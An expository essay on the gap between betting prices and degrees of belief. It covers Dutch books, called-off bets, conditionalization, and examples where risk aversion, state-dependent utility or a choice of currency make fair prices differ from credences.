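# Betting Prices and Credences: Why the Price an Agent Quotes for a Bet Can Differ from Its Probability

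## Bets, betting quotients and credences

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone certain that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 1 in rain, someone certain that it will stay dry has a credence of 0, and most people are usually somewhere in between. A betting price is the amount a person will pay for a bet, such as a ticket that pays out if it rains. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed theories of probability that measure a person's belief by the bets the person will take. In simple cases the price and the credence are the same number. Whether they have to be is disputed, and much of the dispute is about when the bettor pays and in which circumstances the bet takes effect.

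### The parts of a bet

Take a ticket that pays $20 if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and let its price be $12. The $20 is the stake, the sum that a winning ticket pays. The price divided by the stake is the betting quotient, here 0.6. A buyer who wins ends up $8 ahead, since the $12 is gone either way, and a buyer who loses is $12 down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form, following de Finetti. For a bet on a hypothesis H with stake S and betting quotient q, the buyer pays qS and nets the following:

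| H | Net payoff to the buyer |
|---|---|
| True | S − qS |
| False | −qS |

Bookmakers usually quote odds instead. A bettor who risks a to win b bets at a quotient of a/(a + b), so risking $12 to win $8 again gives a quotient of 12/20.

Now let the buyer have credence p in H. The expected value of the bet is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the buyer's credence that it will come about:

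p(S − qS) + (1 − p)(−qS) = S(p − q)

A bet is worth buying when its quotient q is below the agent's credence p, and worth selling when q is above p. When the two are equal, the bet's expected value is zero. If the stake is one unit of money, the price equals the quotient. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, calls this a unit bet. In its example, a reader with credence 0.8 in rain can buy a unit bet on rain for £0.70. The expected gain is £0.10.

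An agent's fair price for a ticket is the price at which it is equally willing to buy or sell. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, likewise count a bet as fair for an agent who would take either side of it. The price must hold for both sides because an agent who knows which side it will take has a reason to quote a price that is too low or too high. *The subjective theory* describes a procedure meant to prevent this. A psychologist, Ms A, wants to measure Mr B's belief in some event. Mr B names a betting quotient before Ms A chooses the stake, which may be positive (he buys) or negative (he sells). He would name a low quotient if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. A share dealer is in the same position when a client asks what a share is worth without saying whether she wants to buy or sell.

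Suppose Mr B's credence in rain is 0.6 and he names 0.5, hoping for a cheap ticket. Ms A can then make him sell for 50 cents a ticket that he values at 60, an expected loss of ten cents. He can guarantee an expected value of zero on either side only by naming 0.6. But not knowing which side he will take doesn't guarantee that he will answer honestly. If he thinks Ms A will toss a coin to decide who buys, his expected gain on one side cancels his expected loss on the other whatever he names, so 0.5 is as good for him as 0.6. The definition of a fair price avoids this problem because it concerns the trades he would be willing to make, not the number he would announce in a game with Ms A.

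Selling a ticket on H amounts to betting against H. A seller who takes x for a unit ticket nets x − 1 if H is true and x if it is false. Someone who pays 1 − x for a unit ticket on "not H" nets the same amounts. So an agent whose fair price for rain is 0.6 should have a fair price of 0.4 for no rain. If it quotes something else, it is giving two prices for the same transaction.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning it ranks bets by expected payoff in money, so an extra dollar is worth as much to it after a win as after a loss. When such an agent places a single ordinary bet whose outcome does not depend on the betting, its fair price per unit of stake equals its credence.

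### Two urns and a red ball

A fair coin toss, whose result nobody sees, determines which of two urns is on the table. The urn holds nine red balls and one white if the coin lands tails, and one red and nine white if it lands heads. Someone then draws one ball from the urn at random and shows it to the agent as evidence of how the coin landed.

Before the draw the agent's credence in tails is 1/2. Its credences in the four possible combinations are:

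| | Red | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The conditional credence in H given E, written P(H|E), is the ratio P(H and E)/P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero. Here it is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Bayes' rule reaches the same figure from the contents of the urns:

P(tails|red) = P(red|tails) × P(tails) / P(red) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

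Counting the balls also works. The two urns hold twenty balls in total, and each ball is equally likely to be drawn. Ten are red, and nine of those are in the tails urn.

So far, 0.9 is only a ratio of credences that the agent holds before the draw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, this ratio has little bearing on how anyone should reason without a further principle, conditionalization. Under this principle, a rational agent that becomes certain of E, and learns nothing beyond E, adopts its earlier P(H|E) as its new credence in H, called the posterior. An agent that conditionalizes raises its credence in tails from 1/2 to 9/10 after seeing a red ball, or lowers it to 1/10 after seeing a white one.

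### A bet that the seller may cancel

An agent can bet on tails given red before the draw by buying a called-off bet. If the ball turns out white, the seller cancels the bet and refunds the price. In *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, Baratgin describes how de Finetti used such bets as a model for conditional statements. On de Finetti's account, a bet on "If red, then tails" is won if the ball is red and the coin landed tails, lost if the ball is red and the coin landed heads, and void if the ball is white.

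At price q for a stake of $1, the buyer faces these payoffs:

| Outcome | Credence before the draw | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red and tails | 0.45 | 1 − q |
| Red and heads | 0.05 | −q |
| White (bet cancelled, price refunded) | 0.50 | 0 |

For any hypothesis H and evidence E, the expected value is

P(H and E)(1 − q) − P(not-H and E)q = P(H and E) − P(E)q = P(E)(P(H|E) − q)

which is zero exactly when q = P(H|E). That value is the called-off price, the fair price quoted now for a called-off bet on H given E, per unit of stake. In the example it is 0.9. At that price the buyer has a 0.45 chance of gaining 10 cents and a 0.05 chance of losing 90, and each of these contributes 4.5 cents to the sum, with opposite signs.

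P(E) affects how much a good deal is worth but not the fair price. At 80 cents, an ordinary bet made after a red ball is drawn has an expected value of 10 cents. The called-off bet at the same price has an expected value of 5 cents, because half the time the seller returns the money. A plain ticket on "red and tails" has a lower fair price, 0.45, because it loses if the ball is white instead of being refunded.

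A called-off bet can be built out of two ordinary bets, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books. In the urn example, the agent buys two tickets before the draw. The first pays $1 if the ball is red and the coin landed tails, and its fair price is 45 cents. The second pays 90 cents if the ball is white, and it also costs 45 cents because white has a credence of one half. If the ball is white, the second ticket returns the full 90 cents the agent spent. If the ball is red, the second ticket is worthless, and the agent has in effect paid 90 cents for a $1 bet on tails. So anyone who accepts both ordinary prices, and is willing to hold both tickets at once, has already accepted 0.9 for the called-off bet.

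### Three numbers that all come to 0.9

The example now contains three quantities that are easy to run together:

| Quantity | What it is | When the agent has it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off price | A price for a bet on tails that the seller cancels if the ball is white | Before the draw | 0.9 |
| Price after the evidence | A price for an ordinary bet on tails | After seeing red | 0.9 |
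| Posterior | A credence in tails | After seeing red | 0.9 |

The payoff table above gives the called-off price, and conditionalization gives the posterior. Once a risk-neutral agent has seen the red ball, buying one ordinary ticket on tails at price q has an expected value of 0.9(1 − q) − 0.1q, or 0.9 − q, so the ticket's fair price after the evidence is 0.9.

This agreement can easily fail. Suppose Ana quotes 0.9 for the called-off bet, then sees the red ball and raises her credence in tails only to 0.7. If she is risk-neutral, her new price is also 0.7, which matches her new credence but not the price she quoted before the draw. Ben updates to 0.9, as conditionalization requires, but he dislikes risk. He will pay at most 80 cents for a ticket and wants more than 90 cents to sell one, so he has a definite credence but no fair price.

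### Choosing before the draw

A different way to face the same bet is to decide in advance. A policy is a rule that states what to do in each evidential state the agent might be in. Suppose the agent knows that, whatever the colour of the ball, a seller will then offer it one ticket on tails for 80 cents. There are four policies, and the agent can judge each of them ex ante, that is, with the credences it holds before the evidence arrives:

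| Policy | Expected value ex ante |
|---|---|
| Buy after either colour | −$0.30 |
| Buy only after red | +$0.05 |
| Buy only after white | −$0.35 |
| Never buy | $0 |

The best policy is to buy only after red. It is worth 5 cents, the same as the called-off bet at 80 cents, because the two have the same payoffs in every case. An agent that makes no plan and decides using its posterior after seeing the ball does the same thing: it buys after red, when the ticket is worth 90 cents to it, and refuses after white, when the ticket is worth 10 cents. An updateless agent, which acts in every evidential state on the policy that is best ex ante, also makes the same choices here.

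It also doesn't matter which of the two main theories of rational choice the agent follows. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value given that the agent performs it, counting what the act is evidence for. Buying a ticket neither changes which urn is on the table nor provides evidence about it, so after a red ball is drawn, both theories value the ticket at 90 cents.

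Parts of this agreement may hold by definition, while others need conditions and can fail. De Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting quotients, which makes the posterior equal the price after the evidence by definition. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls that identification "indefensible", and anyone who agrees needs an argument that the two match, with conditions that rule out cases like Ben's. For an agent that ranks bets by expected payoff, the equality of the called-off price and P(tails|red) follows by algebra, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology lists willingness to bet in this way as a separate assumption, which it credits to de Finetti. Conditionalization is a norm, and an agent can violate it, as Ana does. The remaining link is between the called-off price and the price after the evidence. A buyer who took the called-off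 bet at 90 cents and then saw a red ball holds the same ticket as a buyer who waited for the red ball and then paid 90 cents, but they chose their prices with different evidence. This leaves open whether an agent that fixed its policy before the draw must quote its posterior after seeing the ball.

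## The view that a credence is a betting price

Under de Finetti's definition, an agent's credence is its betting price, so the two cannot differ. If Mr B's fair price for a $1 ticket on rain is 60 cents, his credence in rain is 0.6, and nothing else about his state of mind could show that number to be wrong.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to setting up a scale for mass. Physicists could call a chunk of iron the standard kilogram and stipulate that an object has a mass of n kilograms if it balances against n copies of the chunk. In the betting definition, the $1 stake corresponds to the standard kilogram, and the fair price corresponds to the point of balance.

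### Why Ramsey turned to bets

Ramsey used bets to measure belief, but more cautiously. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he first considered two other methods. One was a "psychogalvanometer", an imaginary instrument for measuring the strength of a belief. The other was introspection, on the theory that a strong belief comes with a strong feeling of conviction. He thought this theory was plainly false, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. *The subjective theory* gives the example of someone cutting a slice of bread, who is very sure it isn't poisonous and has no particular feeling about it, but is ready to eat it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far someone is prepared to act on it, and a bet is an action with a number attached. He also thought betting was an ordinary kind of action, since anyone who goes to the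 station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

Ramsey saw the limits of money bets. If the stakes are large, the price a person quotes depends on what they can afford to lose, and if the stakes are small, people may not bother to think about them. He also remarked that offering someone a bet can change the opinion it was supposed to reveal. To avoid the problem with money, he replaced it with utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome, which he proposed to work out from the person's choices. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped the psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

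De Finetti's early papers set the stakes of bets in money, and *The subjective theory* sides with him. A £500 bet on rain is unreasonable for someone whose entire savings are £500, but a psychologist can usually find a stake large enough to make a person think and too small to harm them. Ramsey's method of measuring utility required a person to rank all possible courses of the world, which nobody can do. De Finetti could use his method in a classroom. He had his students and the porter name betting quotients for Italian football matches, and the porter nearly always did best.

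The definition lets an observer find out how strongly someone believes something. This suited de Finetti, a lifelong pragmatist according to Suppes's *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*. The definition also gives a reason for the rules of probability. John Maynard Keynes had held that probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, which people can perceive. Ramsey answered that he didn't perceive any such relation and suspected that nobody else did. If he was right, Keynes had no good explanation of why probabilities should add up as they do. Betting prices should follow the rules because someone whose prices break them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens.

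### A sure loss from three prices

A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. Suppose Mr B's fair price is 40 cents for a $1 ticket on his team winning tomorrow, 20 cents for one on a draw, and 50 cents for one on "win or draw". (The three prices come from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, but the football example does not.) The first two prices add up to 60 cents, so they are inconsistent with the third. Ms A sells him the tickets on a win and on a draw, and buys the ticket on "win or draw" from him.

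| Result | Win ticket, bought at 40¢ | Draw ticket, bought at 20¢ | "Win or draw" ticket, sold at 50¢ | Mr B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Draw | −0.40 | +0.80 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Defeat | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The two tickets he bought pay out in exactly the same circumstances as the one he sold, and he paid 60 cents for them and received 50 for the other, so he loses 10 cents whatever happens. If his price for "win or draw" had been 70 cents, Ms A would have made the same three trades in the opposite direction. She can't guarantee herself a profit either way when the price is exactly 60 cents. To avoid a sure loss, he therefore has to follow the addition rule, which sets the price of "one or the other" at the sum of the two events' prices when they can't both happen.

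The remaining basic rules are easier to justify. Someone who pays more than $1 for a $1 ticket loses whether or not the ticket wins, and so does someone who pays another person to take a ticket away. A ticket on something that is bound to happen is certain to pay $1, so at any other price either the buyer or the seller is sure to lose. The Dutch book theorem combines these results. It states that if a set of betting quotients violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a loss.

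### Deriving the price of a called-off bet

The expected-value calculation of the called-off price relied on credences that already follow the probability rules. The argument from sure loss starts with less. It takes three prices that the agent quotes separately and asks how they have to fit together:

- a is the price of a $1 ticket on "H and E";
- b is the price of a $1 ticket on E;
- c is the price of a $1 called-off ticket on H, which the seller refunds if E is false.

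An agent can either buy the called-off ticket, or buy one ticket on "H and E" and sell c tickets on E. Selling those c tickets brings in cb, and the agent pays out c if E is true.

| Outcome | Buy the called-off ticket | Buy "H and E", sell c tickets on E |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 1 − c | 1 − c + (cb − a) |
| E but not H | −c | −c + (cb − a) |
| Not E | 0 | cb − a |

The two columns differ by the same amount, cb − a, in every row. If that amount is positive, the second way of betting is better no matter what happens. But the agent regards all of these prices as fair in both directions, so a bettor can get it to buy the called-off ticket and take the losing side of the other two trades. It then loses cb − a for certain. If the amount is negative, the bettor reverses everything. The agent is safe only if

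a = cb

and therefore, as long as b is above zero, c = a/b. The called-off price must be the price of "H and E" divided by the price of E. If b is zero then a has to be zero too, and the equation puts no limit on c.

Suppose Mr B's team has a star striker who may be injured. His price for "the striker plays and the team wins" is a = 0.2, and his price for "the striker plays" is b = 0.5. His price is c = 0.6 for a bet on the team to win that is called off, with his money returned, if the striker doesn't play. Because cb is 0.3 and a is 0.2, Ms A can take 10 cents from him whatever happens. She sells him the called-off ticket for 60 cents, buys a ticket on "plays and wins" from him for 20 cents, and sells him six-tenths of a ticket on "plays" for 30 cents.

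| Outcome | Called-off ticket, bought | "Plays and wins" ticket, sold | 0.6 of a "plays" ticket, bought | Mr B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays, team wins | +0.40 | −0.80 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Plays, team doesn't win | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Doesn't play | 0 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Mr B can fix this by raising a to 0.3, lowering c to 0.4 or lowering b to a third. The theorem doesn't determine which he should choose. De Finetti was happy with this result, because he thought that two reasonable people with the same evidence could assign different probabilities.

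Many textbooks follow Andrey Kolmogorov in defining conditional probability as a ratio. In *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, Fuchs and Schack (2018) point out that the ratio is a theorem in the betting approach, because each of the three prices is defined independently. They also stress that the agent quotes all three prices at the same time, before it knows whether E is true, so the theorem doesn't constrain the prices the agent will quote later.

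John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that a person whose prices follow the rules can't be made to lose for certain. For example, after Mr B raises a to 0.3, his prices give the three outcomes in the table probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Weighted by these probabilities, the payoffs of each ticket at his prices average zero. The average for the called-off ticket is 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0. Any combination of the tickets must also average zero, so none can lose money in every row, because its average would then be negative.

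Kemeny and Lehman's result covers finite sets of bets, and de Finetti thought the argument should stop there. Kolmogorov's full system extends the addition rule to infinitely many events, but de Finetti rejected this extension, partly because nobody places infinitely many bets. Without it, every positive whole number can have the same probability, zero. The extended rule forbids this because the zeros would have to add up to one.

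### What the proofs assume about the agent

The two Dutch books above work only if Mr B satisfies four assumptions:

1. He has a fair price for every event in question. Real share dealers quote one price for buying and a higher one for selling. De Finetti admitted that exact degrees of belief were a fiction and defended them as a useful one, because mathematics needs exact numbers even when its inputs are approximate.
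2. His price per unit of stake doesn't depend on the size of the stake. Otherwise six-tenths of a ticket might not cost him six-tenths of the price.
3. Bets that he finds fair one at a time are also fair as a package.
4. He prefers one option to another if it pays more whatever happens.

The third assumption has attracted the most criticism. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, discusses a man with $2 in his pocket who needs to get home. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He would gladly risk $1 to win $6 if a die lands on six, or make the same bet on a five. But he reasonably refuses to make both bets, because if he loses both he has to walk, even though the pair has twice the expected gain in dollars of either bet alone. If bets that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together, then Mr B could refuse Ms A's three trades as a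 set while standing by each of his prices.

Armendt replies that this man should already have objected to the second assumption. Doubling his stake on the six would also put his bus fare at risk, so he would refuse that too. Anyone who worries about losses adding up will quote different prices for different stakes, so the third assumption rules out few cases that the second hasn't already. Armendt acknowledges that this reply doesn't cover every case. Someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow policies that together cover the same risks, and fear of losses adding up doesn't explain that.

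Armendt also holds that a person is more careful when a sailboat is at stake than when an umbrella is, but has the same degree of belief in a storm tomorrow. This is plausible, but someone who defines the belief as the price can't consistently accept it. If the price changes with the stake, the person has a different credence for each stake under that definition, unless the definition is limited to a certain range of stakes. Ramsey's alternative of using bets that pay in utility would help in the case of the man at the bus stop, since the payoff would then include the walk home. But an observer would have to know the man's utilities before inferring anything about his beliefs from his bets.

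### Why a sure loss matters

Even if Mr B meets all four assumptions, he may never meet Ms A, and he can always refuse to bet. He might even gain from his bad prices, because he is certain to win 10 cents if someone makes the three football trades with him in the opposite direction. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he blocks the argument that it favours incoherent prices by saying we should assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A person with coherent prices will then also take a guaranteed 10 cents from anyone who offers it, so Mr B's prices expose him to sure losses without giving him any sure gains that a coherent person would miss.

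Ramsey's own explanation doesn't require a bookmaker. He wrote that if someone's beliefs broke the rules of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form" in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Mr B values the same payoffs at 60 cents when they are sold as two tickets and at 50 cents when they are sold as one. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency" and treats the loss as a dramatic way of showing it. On his reading, the Dutch book argument is about the inconsistency in Mr B's evaluations, so it would hold even if there were no bookmakers.

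This explanation fits de Finetti's definition especially well because he defines beliefs as prices, so a fault in Mr B's prices is also a fault in his beliefs. Anyone who distinguishes credences from prices has to show that the one fault implies the other.

### Bets people make and bets they would make

The simplest version of the definition, that a credence is the price at which someone actually trades, can't be right because people have opinions about many things they never bet on. A trade also reveals only a limit on how much someone values a bet. If Mr B buys a ticket for 60 cents, an observer learns only that he values it at 60 cents or more.

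A better, dispositional version defines Mr B's credence in rain as the price at which he would buy or sell a ticket if someone offered him the trade. He can have such a price without receiving an offer, just as a piece of iron that nobody has weighed would still balance against a certain number of standard kilograms. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a definition of this form. The dispositional version covers all of Mr B's opinions, but it must specify the circumstances of the offer. He might refuse every bet because he disapproves of gambling, or because he suspects that anyone offering to bet on the weather has seen a better forecast.

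Some philosophers have therefore imagined an agent that must post prices and accept whatever stakes and directions an opponent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a difficulty that Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara raised for this approach. Suppose Ana has to post a price on whether an enormous number is prime. She has no idea, so 0.5 seems the reasonable degree of confidence. But an opponent who has worked out the answer can take money from her for certain at any price between 0 and 1. If the stakes are high enough to bankrupt her, she does better to post 0 or 1 and hope she has guessed correctly, so her best price is a poor guide to what she believes.

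Fuchs and Schack use a milder definition of a probability, as the price the agent regards as fair. Ana can regard 50 cents as fair without posting it, which avoids the problem of the forced bet. But an observer can no longer read her credence directly from her behaviour, which was a large part of the original definition's appeal.

### Measuring a belief and defining it

The comparison with mass suggests an objection to the definition. We can say that a balance with a rusty pivot gives the wrong reading because mass has other effects, such as making an object hard to lift. Betting prices seem to go wrong in the same way. Someone who dislikes risk, or who would value money less if the hypothesis were true, may quote a price that misstates the strength of their belief. A strict follower of de Finetti can't say this, because the definition equates the strength of a belief with the price. Armendt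 thinks it is unnecessary to define the strength of a belief as a betting price. He takes a belief to be a state that influences a person's choices, and bets to be a good guide to it usually, or under certain conditions.

A defender of the definition can ask what this state is supposed to be, apart from the choices. Suppose two people would choose alike in every possible situation, but one of them believes more strongly that it will rain. They would never act differently, and it is hard to see what the difference in belief would explain. Calling it a difference in feeling doesn't help. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that there is no obvious reason why anyone ought to have the strongest possible feeling about every logical truth, or why a feeling should guide choices as credences do.

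This is a good answer to anyone who thinks of credence as a private sensation. It is weaker against Armendt, who agrees that beliefs show up in choices and denies only that one kind of choice defines them. Ben, who is risk-averse, would pay at most 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If he would rather be given this ticket than one with an 85% chance of paying $1, but would rather be given one with a 95% chance than this ticket, his credence in tails is around 0.9. That credence affects his choices, even though it differs from his buying price.

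De Finetti eventually moved away from bets. In one of his last papers he wrote that betting belongs to the theory of games, and that he had developed "proper scoring rules" for this reason. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. One such rule uses the squared error. If Mr B announces x for rain, his penalty is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.6, his expected penalty is 0.24 if he announces 0.6, and 0.25 if he announces either 0.5 or 0.7. He minimizes his expected penalty by announcing his actual credence, and he has no opponent whose behavior he needs to predict.

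The change makes sense if bets and scores measure the same thing and one measures it better. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that a credence is a betting price by definition, since a number from a scoring rule would then be a different quantity. Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that the standard objections to de Finetti overlook central parts of his philosophy and are largely unfounded. He reads de Finetti as an instrumentalist, who treats a theory as a tool and doesn't require it to describe a hidden reality. An instrumentalist can exchange one procedure for a more convenient one without claiming that either measures a quantity in Mr B's head.

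## The view that prices measure credences only under conditions

If a credence is a mental state in its own right, a betting price is only evidence of it, and the evidence can mislead. For instance, Ben's dislike of risk keeps his buying price for a ticket on tails below his credence that it will land tails. People who hold this view can still use bets to measure belief, but they have to say when a price is reliable and whether a better-designed bet would help when it isn't.

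### Why Eriksson and Hájek reject the definition

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue for this view in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). Philosophers usually defend probabilism, the claim that a rational agent's credences obey the probability axioms, by first saying what credences are and then showing that it would be irrational for credences, so understood, to violate the axioms. Eriksson and Hájek complain that most of the literature concentrates on the second step and takes the first for granted. If credences aren't betting prices, the Dutch book theorem could be correct and still have no bearing on probabilism.

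In "What Are Degrees of Belief?", Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that the main accounts of credences all fail. They reject de Finetti's reduction of credences to bets, Richard Jeffrey's milder proposal that bets measure credences, and the theories of Ramsey, David Lewis and Patrick Maher, which analyze credences through preferences and decisions more generally. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has opinions but no preferences. He may think rain is likely, but he doesn't care what happens, so he has no reason to prefer either side of a bet. A definition based on prices, or on preferences of any kind, would imply that he has no credences.

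The example of the monk, who has credences but no preferences, is a good reason to think that believing and preferring are different. It is less clear that anyone could have beliefs without any preferences. What would make the monk's credence in rain 0.7 rather than 0.9? He could tell us the number, but telling us is an act, and he has no preference for telling the truth.

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that "degree of belief" should be a primitive concept, one not defined in terms of anything else. We would understand it through the theory of rational belief and decision that uses it. This avoids the counterexamples, but it gives an observer no way to find out anyone's credence.

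The philosopher Konek explores a different approach that starts from comparative beliefs, such as being more confident that it will rain than that tomorrow's match will end in a draw. If a person's comparisons are orderly enough, it follows from a representation theorem that some probability function agrees with all of them. Comparisons with an urn can then supply numbers, so that someone who thinks rain exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100 has a credence of 0.6 in rain. This requires no prize, so even the monk could have credences in this sense.

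An agent who calculates betting prices can also quote ones that don't match his opinions. Pruss (2021), in *Credences and decision-theoretic behavior*, considers the proposition that exactly two of the last six coin tosses in the world landed heads. Its probability is 15/64, and for small sums he would bet at exactly that rate, although he doubts that his confidence is so precise. He then imagines glancing at the formula and misjudging its value as about three quarters, so that he would say the proposition is probably true. But whenever someone offers him a bet, he carefully works through the formula and doesn't compare the result with his opinion, so he values a ticket that pays $19 if the proposition is true at $4.45.

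A follower of de Finetti could insist that Pruss's credence in this case is 15/64 and that he misdescribes it. But Pruss would be surprised to learn that the proposition was false, and any choice he made without doing the calculation would reflect his guess of three quarters. The price shows which formula he used, and he could get the same price from a calculator.

### When a dollar is worth more if the hypothesis is false

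Even someone who bets according to their real opinion can quote a price that differs from their credence. Suppose that Carla, a farmer, will have $100,000 if her crop survives the winter and $50,000 if frost kills it. Her credence that it will survive is 1/2. What is her fair price for a small bet on survival?

Let H be the hypothesis that the crop survives, p her credence in H, and w₁ and w₀ her wealth if H is true and false. Write u(w) for her utility at wealth w. If she buys a ticket with stake s at betting quotient q, her expected utility is

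p u(w₁ + s(1 − q)) + (1 − p) u(w₀ − sq)

To see whether a very small bet is worth making, we differentiate this with respect to s and set s to zero. The result is

p(1 − q) u′(w₁) − (1 − p)q u′(w₀)

where u′(w) is her marginal utility, the rate at which an extra dollar adds to her utility when her wealth is w. She wants to buy if the result is positive and to sell if it is negative. Her fair price makes it zero:

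q = p u′(w₁) / (p u′(w₁) + (1 − p) u′(w₀))

A common assumption is that utility is the logarithm of wealth, which makes u′(w) equal to 1/w. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to Carla if the crop survives as it is if the crop fails. Measuring wealth in thousands of dollars, her price is

q = (0.5/100) / (0.5/100 + 0.5/50) = 0.005/0.015 = 1/3

Suppose a farmer thinks frost is as likely to kill her crop as not. She would pay only 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the crop survives, but 67 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. These prices are reasonable, because the second ticket insures her against losing the crop. But an observer who took them as her credences would conclude that she thought frost twice as likely to kill the crop as not.

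Making the stake smaller doesn't help, since the formula already assumes a very small stake. If Carla's wealth were the same whether or not H is true, the two marginal utilities would cancel for a small stake, leaving q = p even if she is risk-averse. Her price differs from her probability because H is correlated with how much she needs the money. In an extreme case, H might be "the dollar will become worthless". A ticket that pays in dollars if H is true is then worth nothing to anyone, however confident they are in H.

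A bookmaker can't detect the problem either, because Carla's prices of 1/3 and 2/3 add up to 1 and so don't expose her to a Dutch book. Finance theorists routinely work with prices like these, which they call "risk-neutral probabilities", and don't assume that they match anyone's beliefs.

### Dollars and yen

Even if we knew Carla's utility function, correcting her prices would be harder than it looks. In *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane use an example with two currencies to show why.

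Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. Dana's fair price in dollars is 1/3 for a bet on each of these three states, at any reasonable stake. Now offer her bets in yen, with all payments made tomorrow, once the exchange rate is known. A yen will be worth one cent in the first state, 0.8 cents in the second and two thirds of a cent in the third. Her fair quotient in yen for each state is proportional to her dollar price times the dollar value of a yen in that state:

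1/100 : 1/125 : 1/150 = 15 : 12 : 10

These numbers add up to 37, so her yen prices are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37. As a check, the next table lists Dana's net payoff, converted into dollars, for tickets with a stake of ¥3,700.

| Ticket | Price | 100 yen to the dollar | 125 yen to the dollar | 150 yen to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 100 yen | ¥1,500 | +$22 | −$12 | −$10 |
| On 125 yen | ¥1,200 | −$12 | +$20 | −$8 |
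| On 150 yen | ¥1,000 | −$10 | −$8 | +$18 |

Each row adds up to zero, so the three bets are fair for someone whose dollar prices are equal. Dana's yen prices also add up to one, so they are coherent. If credences are betting prices, her credence in the first state is both 1/3 and 15/37 (about 0.41).

Two agents with different credences can quote the same betting prices, so Dana's prices alone can't establish that her dollar prices show her real credences. The fact that she lives in New York and spends dollars is a reason to think they do, but Yuki, who lives in Tokyo and values money by the yen it amounts to, quotes the same prices. Yuki's credences in the three states are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37. Her fair quotients for dollar bets are proportional to 15 × 100, 12 × 125 and 10 × 150, which are all equal, so she quotes 1/3 for each state, as Dana does. They also quote the same prices for yen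 bets and agree about every other bet in money.

### Any probability fits the same preferences

The result behind this example is more general. Take an agent who maximizes expected utility over a finite number of states, and whose choices don't affect which state comes about. Let P(s) be its credence in state s, and let U(s, x) be the value it places on outcome x in that state. An act f leads to outcome f(s) in state s, so its expected utility is

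Σ P(s) U(s, f(s))

Now take any other probability function Q that gives zero to exactly the same states as P. For each state where Q(s) is above zero, define a new utility function:

V(s, x) = [P(s)/Q(s)] U(s, x)

In the remaining states V can be anything, because those states add nothing to either sum. Multiplying by Q(s) cancels the denominator, so for every act

Σ Q(s) V(s, f(s)) = Σ P(s) U(s, f(s))

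An agent with credences Q and utilities V therefore ranks all acts as the original agent does. We can infer from an agent's preferences which states it considers impossible, but we can infer nothing else about its credences without assumptions about its utilities.

For example, someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the three exchange rates would make all of Dana's choices if a dollar were worth 2/3, 10/9 and 5/3 units of utility in the respective states, because each credence multiplied by the corresponding utility is 1/3. Watching how Dana bets after she learns something wouldn't distinguish her from this person. If she learns that the third state is false, the third term drops out of both expected utility sums, and the other terms still match.

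A defender of the betting definition can choose a currency and define credences by prices in it, much as one chooses a standard kilogram. But switching from kilograms to pounds multiplies every mass by the same number, which preserves their ratios, while switching from dollars to yen changes the ratios between Dana's prices. She appears equally confident in the first and third states if she bets in dollars, and 50% more confident in the first if she bets in yen.

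The usual solution is to assume that some prize is equally valuable in every state. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice uses this assumption to derive a unique probability function from preferences. But Dana's preferences are consistent with either dollars or yen being such a prize. An observer needs other evidence to decide between them, such as what Dana spends her money on or what she has read about exchange rates. The problem also affects statistics, where people often treat losses as numbers without units. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2011) examines how the currency used to pay losses affects the ranking of decisions.

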